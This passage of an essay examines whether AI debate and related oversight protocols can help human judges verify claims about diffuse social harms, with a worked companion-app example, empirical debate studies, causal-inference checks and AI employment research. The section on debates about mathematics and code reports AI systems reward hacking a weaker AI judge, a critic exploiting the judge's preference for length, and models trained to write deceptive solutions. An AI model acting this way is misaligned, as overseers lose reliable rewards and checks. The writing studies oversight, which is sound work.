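4. After a set number of rounds, the judge decides the sub-claim that remains.

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate. A block is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong. Bob chooses how often to check each sub-claim to maximize his minimum chance of finding an error, whichever block is false. The sensitivity is 1 divided by that minimum.

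For example, suppose a verdict fails only if its comparison group is unsound or both of its two surveys are inaccurate. Bob should check the comparison group half the time and each survey a quarter of the time. If the verdict fails for either reason, he has at least an even chance of picking something false, so the sensitivity is 2.

Costs multiply from one level to the next. If every level has sensitivity ρ and there are d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a chance of at least 1 in ρ^d. With three levels, the two cases come out as follows:

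| | 66 of 99 papers | 50 of 99 papers |
|---|---|---|
| False papers needed to overturn the majority | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds a false paper | about 1 in 4 | 1 in 50 |
| Sensitivity | about 4 | 50 |
| Cost at three levels | 4³ = 64 | 50³ = 125,000 |

Examining every sub-claim would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. To catch a false claim 95 per cent of the time, the debaters would need about 190 runs in the first case and about 375,000 in the second. Each run would end with one question to the judge, and a panel of experts could answer 190 questions in a few days.

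This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and because the guarantee applies to each individual question. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, which is much easier than knowing which of them are false. An honest Alice must be able to answer the sub-claims correctly and find at least one way of splitting the question that keeps the sensitivity low.

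Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the smallest questions differ, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time. With three levels (d = 3), that is 58 judgements for a sensitivity of 4 and 112,500 for a sensitivity of 50. This result is compatible with the 23 bits of cross-examination because Li and colleagues count the judgements needed to find the error, whereas in cross-examination Bob already knows which gate is wrong.

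Li and colleagues' proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning the debaters can ask the judge questions but cannot see how the judge reaches the answers. Interactive proofs avoid this limit because the verifier can put any number into a known formula, but we have no such formula for human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over to human judgement, though they leave open whether relaxing the assumption in some other way could help.

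### Splitting up the verdict on the app

The report on the app put the gains at 30,000 points and the losses at 36,000, so the net harm disappears if the true losses are 17 per cent lower. Whether debate works with so narrow a margin depends partly on how Alice splits up the argument.

She could split the argument into premises, such as that the survey measured well-being accurately, that the comparison group resembled the users, and that the effects lasted for the whole period. Some of these are fairly easy to judge. For example, a person can check whether the two groups match in age, income and earlier loneliness. But the verdict may need every premise to hold. With 20 such premises the sensitivity is 20, and three levels of them multiply to 8,000.

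Alice could instead split the argument by people. She divides the nine million users into 900 groups of 10,000 and claims that each group lost at least 40 points. If no group gained, at least 150 of these claims must be false for the total loss to be only 30,000 points. One random check therefore has at least a one-in-six chance of finding a false claim. The sensitivity is only 6, even though the margin is still 17 per cent.

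This second split makes the argument stable, but it doesn't help the judge. To check one sub-claim, the judge has to decide whether the app made 10,000 people lose 40 points in total or, say, 30. That is the original counterfactual question, applied to fewer people. If the better comparison group shows a loss of 0.003 points per user, all 900 claims are false. Any claim Bob picks will then be false, but the judge may still approve it.

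Low sensitivity therefore makes errors easy to come across, but the judge still has to recognise them. For the app, splitting the argument by premise gives questions that people can often answer but makes the conclusion sensitive to individual errors, while splitting it by people makes the conclusion more robust but gives questions that are often too hard to answer. A better decomposition might exist, but Alice has to find it before the theorem helps.

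The example of the 99 papers seems to avoid this choice because everyone agrees in advance to believe whatever most of the correct papers support. A regulator could adopt the same rule for companion apps. But each sub-claim would then be that a particular study is correct, and deciding that requires judging the study's comparison group. The rule also has to be a good one, because if it leaves out the users' friends, a debate that follows it will too.

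### What follows when an argument is too fragile

Li and colleagues regard the ban on sensitive arguments as natural. They write that people should be very suspicious of any argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence and also needs fuzzy human judgement at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability condition in the same way, and add that their protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

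This is sound as advice about what to believe. A regulator should not ban the app because of a figure of −6,000 that one plausible change turns into +3,000. But a true conclusion can rest on a fragile argument, so rejecting the argument for net harm does not show that the app was harmless. Suppose Alice argued the opposite, with gains of 30,000 and losses of 27,000. A 10 per cent error in the gains would wipe out the benefit, and if she split the argument by premise she could lose that debate too. Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol returns no answer where stability fails. An overseer should also treat a defeat for fragility as no answer.

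The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. An agency that acts only on demonstrated harm will leave the app on sale, while one that requires proof of safety will keep it off the market. Questions about diffuse harm are likely to stay unresolved often, because the net effect can be a small difference between two large totals. The burden of proof matters even more for a slow loss of human influence, which would continue while the question stayed open.

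The overseer can also ask for a claim that is far less sensitive to numerical error than one about the net effect. For example, "Other users lost at least 20,000 points" remains true even if the actual loss is 44 per cent below the estimate of 36,000. Such a claim may be enough for some decisions. A rule that discouraged heavy use by people who are not isolated could reduce the losses and leave most of the gains alone, and the regulator would not need to know whether the net effect is positive or negative. The judge would still have to accept the comparison group behind the estimate, but a moderate flaw in it would no longer change the conclusion.

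### Debates about stories, mathematics and code

The theorems assume a judge who answers the final question correctly. Researchers have tested real judges mostly on questions with a known answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. Each debater argues for a different answer to a question about the story and can show the judge verified quotations. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong.

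Early results were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates without full access to the text did not help in 2022, and that in 2023 debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from the judge, and that more persuasive debaters raised accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed that judges also became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

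A debate about a story the judge can't see is much easier to judge than one about social harm, because a quotation from the story can settle it, whereas no quotation can show how the app's users would have felt without the app. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses the wider difficulty of simulating the gap between people and a much more capable AI system. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while a weaker AI judge may reason too poorly to follow the debate.

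Prover-verifier training is similar to debate, but no second AI argues the other side. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could verify. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the deceptive ones. An argument that is easy to follow is therefore easier to check only if its writer was trying to be right.

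Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether a critic could make an AI judge more reliable during training. They trained a system to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the system learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent for a system trained on the true answers.

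The critic could exploit the judge too, because the judge favoured length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. 150 words may be enough to point out a wrong step in a calculation, but it is tight for explaining why one comparison group is better than another.

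In other recent tests on tasks with known answers, debate also helped under certain conditions. *When does debate help a weak judge*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which tested debate on code, puzzles and formal proofs, extra rounds made judges harder to exploit. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in a 2025 study, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four games did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

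### Debates about contested claims

Two studies come closer to social harm because they use claims people already have opinions about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and answered again. A session took about 11 minutes.

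Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Consultancy, in which participants heard only one side, left accuracy about the same, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate improved the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points, though its advantage over consultancy was statistically clear only for people with mainstream views. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it only 49 per cent of the time.

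Participants were still overconfident after a debate. Their Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50 per cent" would score 0.25.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded early research into them. They divided 507 participants among five conditions. In the basic debate condition, each participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns a side, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy again did not improve accuracy.

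The debate improved participants' accuracy, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten afterwards. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so more than half of the gain only brought them up to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. In the pooled debate and group-discussion data, 75 per cent of the judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but only 28 per cent of cases met that threshold.

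Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. When the judges began without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Panels of identical AI judges tended to drift towards the majority view whether or not it was right. This unreliability matters because a protocol that needs hundreds of judgements per question costs much less if an AI system can stand in for the human judge.

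All these claims had an answer that the researchers could look up. A claim about how well masks filter particles is also much narrower than a claim about whether requiring masks did more good than harm, which depends on what would have happened without the requirement and how much weight each benefit and harm is given. Carro and colleagues explain that debate experiments avoid such questions because, without an agreed answer, researchers can measure whether a debate changed people's minds but not whether it improved their judgement.

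They identify one exception, an earlier study by several of the same researchers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and AI judges. Nobody could score the verdicts as right or wrong, so the study measured persuasiveness instead. Debaters were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior views, and the judges' prior beliefs also played a significant role. In a debate about how much weight isolated users deserve, either effect could decide the winner without giving the judge a better-founded view. Carro and colleagues plan a separate study of such questions, which would need measures such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

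## Can a claim about what would otherwise have happened be checked without redoing it?

A judge who hears a debate about the companion app must decide how its users would have felt without it. Statisticians frame this question using potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is their well-being if they use the app, and Y(0) is their well-being over the same period if they don't. The app's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can both use the app and not use it, so at least one of the two numbers is always missing. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

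Researchers get round the problem by comparing groups. Suppose the nine million ordinary users average 6.496 on a ten-point well-being scale, and a group of similar non-users averages 6.500. The difference of −0.004 has two parts:

*observed difference = effect on the users + difference that would have existed anyway*

The survey file is the same whether the users would have averaged 6.500 or 6.499 without the app. In the first case, the whole difference is the app's effect. In the second, the effect is only −0.003, and on the report's other figures the app did net good.

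A causal estimate therefore has no certificate, because the research team never saw the scores the users would otherwise have had and cannot give them to a checker. The team assumed that the comparison group's scores could substitute for them, and a checker can only judge how believable that assumption is.

A randomised experiment comes closest to providing a certificate. If coin flips decide who gets the app, any prior differences between the two groups are due to chance, and a checker can inspect how the researchers ran the flips. The coin flip plays a similar role in the protocol for telling two graphs apart. But people usually choose whether to use an app, and many suspected causes of diffuse harm reach a whole country at once.

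### Tests that a bad comparison can fail

Without an experiment, a checker can still look for signs that the comparison is wrong, for example by repeating it with a placebo outcome, one that the suspected cause could not have affected. Lisa Jackson and colleagues did this in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), using the records of about 72,500 older Americans. During the flu season, vaccinated people were 44 per cent less likely to die than unvaccinated people. Before the season began, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented any flu deaths, they were 61 per cent less likely to die. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. The test showed that this comparison could not measure how well the vaccine worked, though it did not show that the vaccine was ineffective.

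The same test for the app would compare users with non-users in the year before the users installed it. If the future users already scored 0.004 points lower, the app cannot have caused that gap.

Placebo outcomes are one kind of negative control, a family of tests that Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen brought together for epidemiologists in *Negative Controls* (2010). A researcher can also replace the cause rather than the outcome. If smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight by acting on the fetus, the mother's smoking should matter much more than the father's. If both had the same association with birth weight, the likelier explanation would be something about households with smokers.

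A third test is to examine trends from before the event. Many studies use difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than another after an event. The method assumes that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened after the event, but anyone with earlier data can check whether the groups were moving in parallel before it.

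These tests take little work once the data are in hand, and a clear failure can discredit a claim. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the claim is right. Suppose many people install the companion app just after a relationship ends. Their earlier scores and trends match those of non-users, so the comparison passes both tests. But their well-being would have fallen in the following months with or without the app, and the study would count the effect of the break-up as an effect of the app.

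A comparison can also pass because the test is too weak to detect the problem. Jonathan Roth showed in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that tests of earlier trends often miss differences large enough to distort the result. For the app, a pre-existing difference of 0.001 points could reverse the conclusion, so a placebo test that could only detect differences of 0.05 points or more would provide almost no reassurance.

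### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A checker can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result, without looking for one. Suppose that 15 per cent of an app's heavy users develop depression, compared with 10 per cent of other people. The risk ratio (RR) is 1.5. A hidden cause such as bereavement could produce this ratio if it were more common among heavy users and made depression more likely.

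If the hidden cause is *a* times as common among heavy users and multiplies the risk of depression by *b*, it can inflate the risk ratio by at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). VanderWeele and Ding, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017), asked how large *a* and *b* must be if they are equal and the hidden cause accounts for the entire result. Solving *a*² / (2*a* − 1) = RR gives a number they called the E-value:

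*E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

For a risk ratio of 1.5, this is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. Bereavement could explain the whole result if it were 2.37 times as common among heavy users and multiplied their risk of depression by 2.37, but not if both numbers were lower. A stronger link to either heavy use or depression can make up for a weaker link to the other. For example, a cause four times as common among heavy users would only have to multiply the risk by 1.8.

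A reader can calculate an E-value in a minute from the published risk ratio. It is most persuasive when the effect is large. Smokers are roughly ten times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and a risk ratio of 10.7 has an E-value of about 20.9. It is hard to think of a hidden cause strong enough to explain that association.

Diffuse harms usually have small risk ratios. If an app raised the share of people with depression from 10 to 10.2 per cent, the risk ratio would be 1.02 and the E-value about 1.16. Small differences in income, sleep or personality could explain that result. In a country of 50 million adults, that increase would mean 100,000 more people with depression, so the harm could be serious even though the evidence for it was fragile.

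The E-value cannot show whether a strong enough hidden cause exists. Using it also means assuming that the study measured depression and app use correctly and compared the right two situations.

### Comparing estimates with an experiment

Robert LaLonde tested how well non-experimental methods work in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In the 1970s an American programme gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, and its organisers chose participants at random from the eligible applicants. LaLonde therefore had a trustworthy estimate that the programme raised men's annual earnings by about $886.

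He then set aside the experiment's control group and compared the same participants with men from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to do. With one survey, the simple difference implied that the programme had cut earnings by $15,578. Adjusting for traits such as age and schooling reduced the apparent loss to $8,067. Comparing changes in earnings instead of levels gave a gain of $425 with that survey and $1,714 with another.

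A checker who had only the survey data could have confirmed the arithmetic behind each of these estimates. Standard tests of the statistical models ruled out some of the bad estimates, but LaLonde found that others could pass and still miss the experimental result.

Methods have improved since then. Dehejia and Wahba (1999) came close to the experimental result for some of LaLonde's men by matching them with survey respondents who had similar characteristics and past earnings. Smith and Todd (2005) found that this success depended heavily on which men the analysis included. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* and found that modern methods gave similar estimates to one another as long as the groups overlapped enough. They warned that this agreement does not make the estimates causal, and recommended placebo tests.

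An experiment can thus expose a bad estimate, but running one means redoing the study. Detecting a very small effect also requires very many participants. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment would need about 4 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.004 points.

### When everyone is affected

Even an experiment that large could miss most of a diffuse harm. Suppose that companion apps slightly weaken social life for everyone, so that users and non-users alike lose 0.01 points, and that users lose a further 0.004, for a total of 0.014. Comparing the two groups would show a loss of only 0.004, because the loss they share cancels out.

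The notation Y(1) and Y(0) hides this problem because it assumes that a person's well-being depends only on their own choice. If other people's choices matter, each person has more than two potential outcomes. A study of someone who quits alone compares everyone staying with only that person leaving, while a study of everyone quitting compares everyone staying with the person and their friends all leaving.

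In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave while other students stayed, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. But TikTok users would on average have paid $28, and Instagram users $10, to have other students at their university leave along with them.

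Taken alone, the first set of prices suggests that both platforms were worth a good deal to their users. The second set implies that many users would be better off if the platforms did not exist, and that they stay partly because they fear missing out. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different counterfactuals. The study covered students and a single month, and a price is not a direct measure of well-being, but the reversal is large.

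Readers can often tell which counterfactual a study used, and can object, for example, that an experiment that paid individuals to quit cannot show what would happen if everyone did. Finding out what would happen takes a new study. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013) reports such a study of a French programme that helped young graduates look for jobs. Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers who got help across 235 local areas, and found that those who got help gained partly at the expense of those who did not. A comparison within one area would have counted the second group's losses as part of the programme's benefit. The method needs separate areas with different amounts of exposure, which are hard to find when a technology spreads everywhere at once.

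### AI and the employment of young workers

The debate over whether AI is reducing employment among young people involves nearly all of these difficulties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and tracked employment in each group after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

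They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

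Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as a pattern in the data and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect. The 19 per cent is AI's effect only if the less exposed occupations show what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI. Critics proposed other explanations as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Others pointed to the end of a hiring boom at technology companies, the growth of remote work, and the pandemic's damage to education.

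### What readers could check

Readers can test some of these explanations against the published results. Higher interest rates or weaker demand for office work should also have hurt experienced workers in the same occupations, so those workers act as a negative control. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. This counts against any explanation that should affect all ages equally, but it does not rule out a general slowdown in hiring, which would mainly hurt people just starting out. American hiring rates have fallen since 2022 across age groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where dependence on new hiring differs less between more and less exposed occupations.

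Readers can also examine the trends before ChatGPT, which were not parallel. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points, and the first 13 only reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap was back at its earlier level by November 2022, so if the decline were only the end of a temporary boom, it should have stopped there.

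That is a fair argument against the boom as a full explanation. But their figures also imply that the decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before it. The first 13 points took about two and a half years and the next 17 took a little over three and a half, a rate of roughly 5 points a year in both periods. AI may have kept a decline going that would otherwise have ended, or a slower change that began earlier may have continued. The trend alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

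The difference between the paper's headline figures is easier to explain. In an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a headline decline of 16 per cent, adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The newer figure of 19 per cent doesn't include that adjustment. On the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 percentage points since.

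### What required the payroll records

Testing most of the rival explanations meant re-analyzing the individual records. The technology slump was relatively easy to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations and found almost the same gap, then removed technology firms and found one only slightly smaller.

For several other explanations, they compared occupations that were similar in the relevant respect. The following estimates show how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018:

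| Trait held constant | Gap in percentage points | Margin of error (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may not fully capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. But the employment gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is a second reason to doubt that interest rates explain it.

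Controlling for education halves the gap, and it is unclear which estimate is better. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, education is a rival explanation and the smaller estimate is better. If AI replaces graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, education is part of how AI has its effect, and controlling for it removes some of what the researchers want to measure. It is hard to tell from the data because AI exposure and college education overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 per cent college graduates. Re-analysis narrowed this disagreement to a question about how AI affects work, which more runs of the same model cannot answer.

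The researchers exposed another problem when they revised their own data. In August 2025 they compared occupations within the same firms, to remove the effects of firm-wide shocks, and estimated a decline of about 11 per cent for young workers in the most exposed fifth. They later improved the match between job codes and exposure ratings, filled in missing occupation codes and added nearly a year of data. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate fell to about 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up.

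Re-running the 2025 code on the 2025 data would have reproduced the original 11 per cent. Outsiders could not easily have done even that, because ADP's agreement with the researchers keeps the payroll records private. Anyone can request the code and download results by occupation, but they would need the payroll records to test a different way of assigning workers to occupations.

### What other data added

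Two competent analyses can disagree even when they use nearly the same method, as happened with studies of AI exposure and remote work. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), used online professional profiles and job postings to study the share of new hires who were junior. In their data, the association with AI exposure disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same specification as closely as they could with the payroll records, the association with AI became stronger and remote work no longer predicted a decline. They attribute the conflict mainly to differences between the samples, though they also identified junior workers by age, while the original study used the seniority of the role. A reader of only one study would have had no reason to suspect that the other data gave the opposite result.

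The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true gap in the survey data could have been zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did better than their peers in the survey data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

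Studies of other outcomes have mixed results. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They did find some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work. These results are consistent with a decline in employment in exposed occupations, because a graduate who fails to get a software job and works in a shop instead reduces employment in software without adding to unemployment.

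*Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a pattern in France closer to the American payroll data. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent drop in junior hiring in office jobs, and noted that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. That overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of AI and remote work in France as well.

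Canadian researchers have been more doubtful about AI's role. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and the study could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population change and trade tensions. Another Statistics Canada study reached the conclusion that MoneySense used as its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada, however, found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mostly because unemployed people had more trouble getting hired.

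There is therefore evidence from several countries of weaker hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites further American and British studies that found it among young workers. This makes it less likely that the basic pattern comes from an error peculiar to ADP's records. It is much weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic affected all these countries at about the same time.

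### How many jobs are missing

Even if AI caused the entire employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, the gap would not show how many jobs young people had lost. Some who could not get jobs in exposed occupations probably took jobs in less exposed ones, which would lower employment in the exposed occupations and raise it in the comparison group.

The published figures give a sense of how much the estimate of missing jobs depends on what would otherwise have happened. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 the first group had lost about 6 workers and the second had gained about 4, a net loss of 2. If the exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent like the others, there would have been 110 workers instead of 98, so 12 jobs are missing. If employment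 would otherwise have stayed flat in both groups, and the second grew only by taking in people who could not get jobs in the first, 2 jobs are missing.

The loss could be larger than 12 if AI also reduced hiring in the less exposed occupations, or smaller than 2 if it created jobs there. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't has the same problem, because a firm that grows by using AI may take customers and workers from its competitors. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

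## Does a finished report show the choices that decided its result?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their estimate of the employment gap both with and without education held constant, so readers could see that this choice roughly halved the estimate. If the paper had included only one figure, a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with it, because economists can defend either choice and the arithmetic behind both is sound.

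Choices like this are harder to challenge than errors. If the team that studied the companion app had counted some users twice, a checker could point to the mistake and the team would have to correct it. A checker who would have picked another comparison group can only disagree. Yet the choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion about the app, while the double counting might change almost nothing.

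With three ways to measure well-being, four comparison groups, three periods and five sets of control variables, the team could produce 180 defensible specifications. A report usually describes one of them. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this range of choices the garden of forking paths.

### What a reader cannot see

If the team ran all 180 specifications and published the most alarming one, its report could read as if it had run only that one. The p-value, the usual safeguard against chance findings, would also stop being reliable. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the test in advance. Twenty independent tests on data with no real effect have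 a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The chance is usually lower for specifications that share a dataset, because they overlap, but readers cannot correct for the search without knowing how many specifications the analyst ran.

Reports also leave out harms that nobody asked about, as the app report left out any harm to the users' friends. A reader has to think of such a harm before noticing that it is missing.

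Reports leave out even some of the choices behind the figure they publish. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared code with written reports for analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. About 64 per cent of the decisions in the code were visible from the text of AI-written reports, and about 53 per cent from the text of human-written ones. Between 7 and 9 per cent of decisions appeared nowhere in the text. A checker with the code can find those, but the final script may not show analyses that someone tried and deleted.

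### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Many-analyst studies, in which independent analysts answer the same question from the same data, show some of the alternatives. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. All the teams used an international survey about whether the government should provide such things as health care, housing and a decent living for the unemployed. The researchers were well qualified (83 per cent had taught data analysis, and 70 per cent had published on the subject or on a relevant method) and had little to gain from a striking result.

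The teams first reproduced a published study that had mostly found no effect of immigration, then designed their own tests. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and no two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of numbers. Breznau and colleagues had recorded the teams' methods, expertise and beliefs to try to explain the differences, but according to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2 per cent of the variance remained unexplained.

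*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a similar case in neuroscience, in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data the same way.

The sociologist Per Engzell thought that the immigration study made social science look worse than it is. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) pointed out that the teams could choose among several measures of immigration and six areas of policy, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Most of their estimates were close to zero, in line with the study they had reproduced. Much of the variation was between estimates from the same team, and researchers routinely report that kind of variation. One team decided that the data could not test the hypothesis reliably and stopped there. In *Reply to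 Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that hypotheses and measurement need care. They answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test.

Engzell's objections make the disagreement less alarming for anyone asking whether immigration has a large effect. They are less reassuring about diffuse harm, where the question is often whether a very small effect is positive or negative. His point about multiple hypotheses also matters for readers, because a headline such as "immigration erodes support for the welfare state" could refer to pensions or to housing, and to the number of immigrants already in a country or the number arriving each year. The analyst's choice among these is part of the framing, but readers can't see it in the headline.

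### The dispute over the analysts' politics

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined whether researchers' politics had influenced their results. Before seeing the data, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and Borjas and Breznau used those answers in their analysis. They had 1,253 estimates from 71 teams, and classed 31 of the teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

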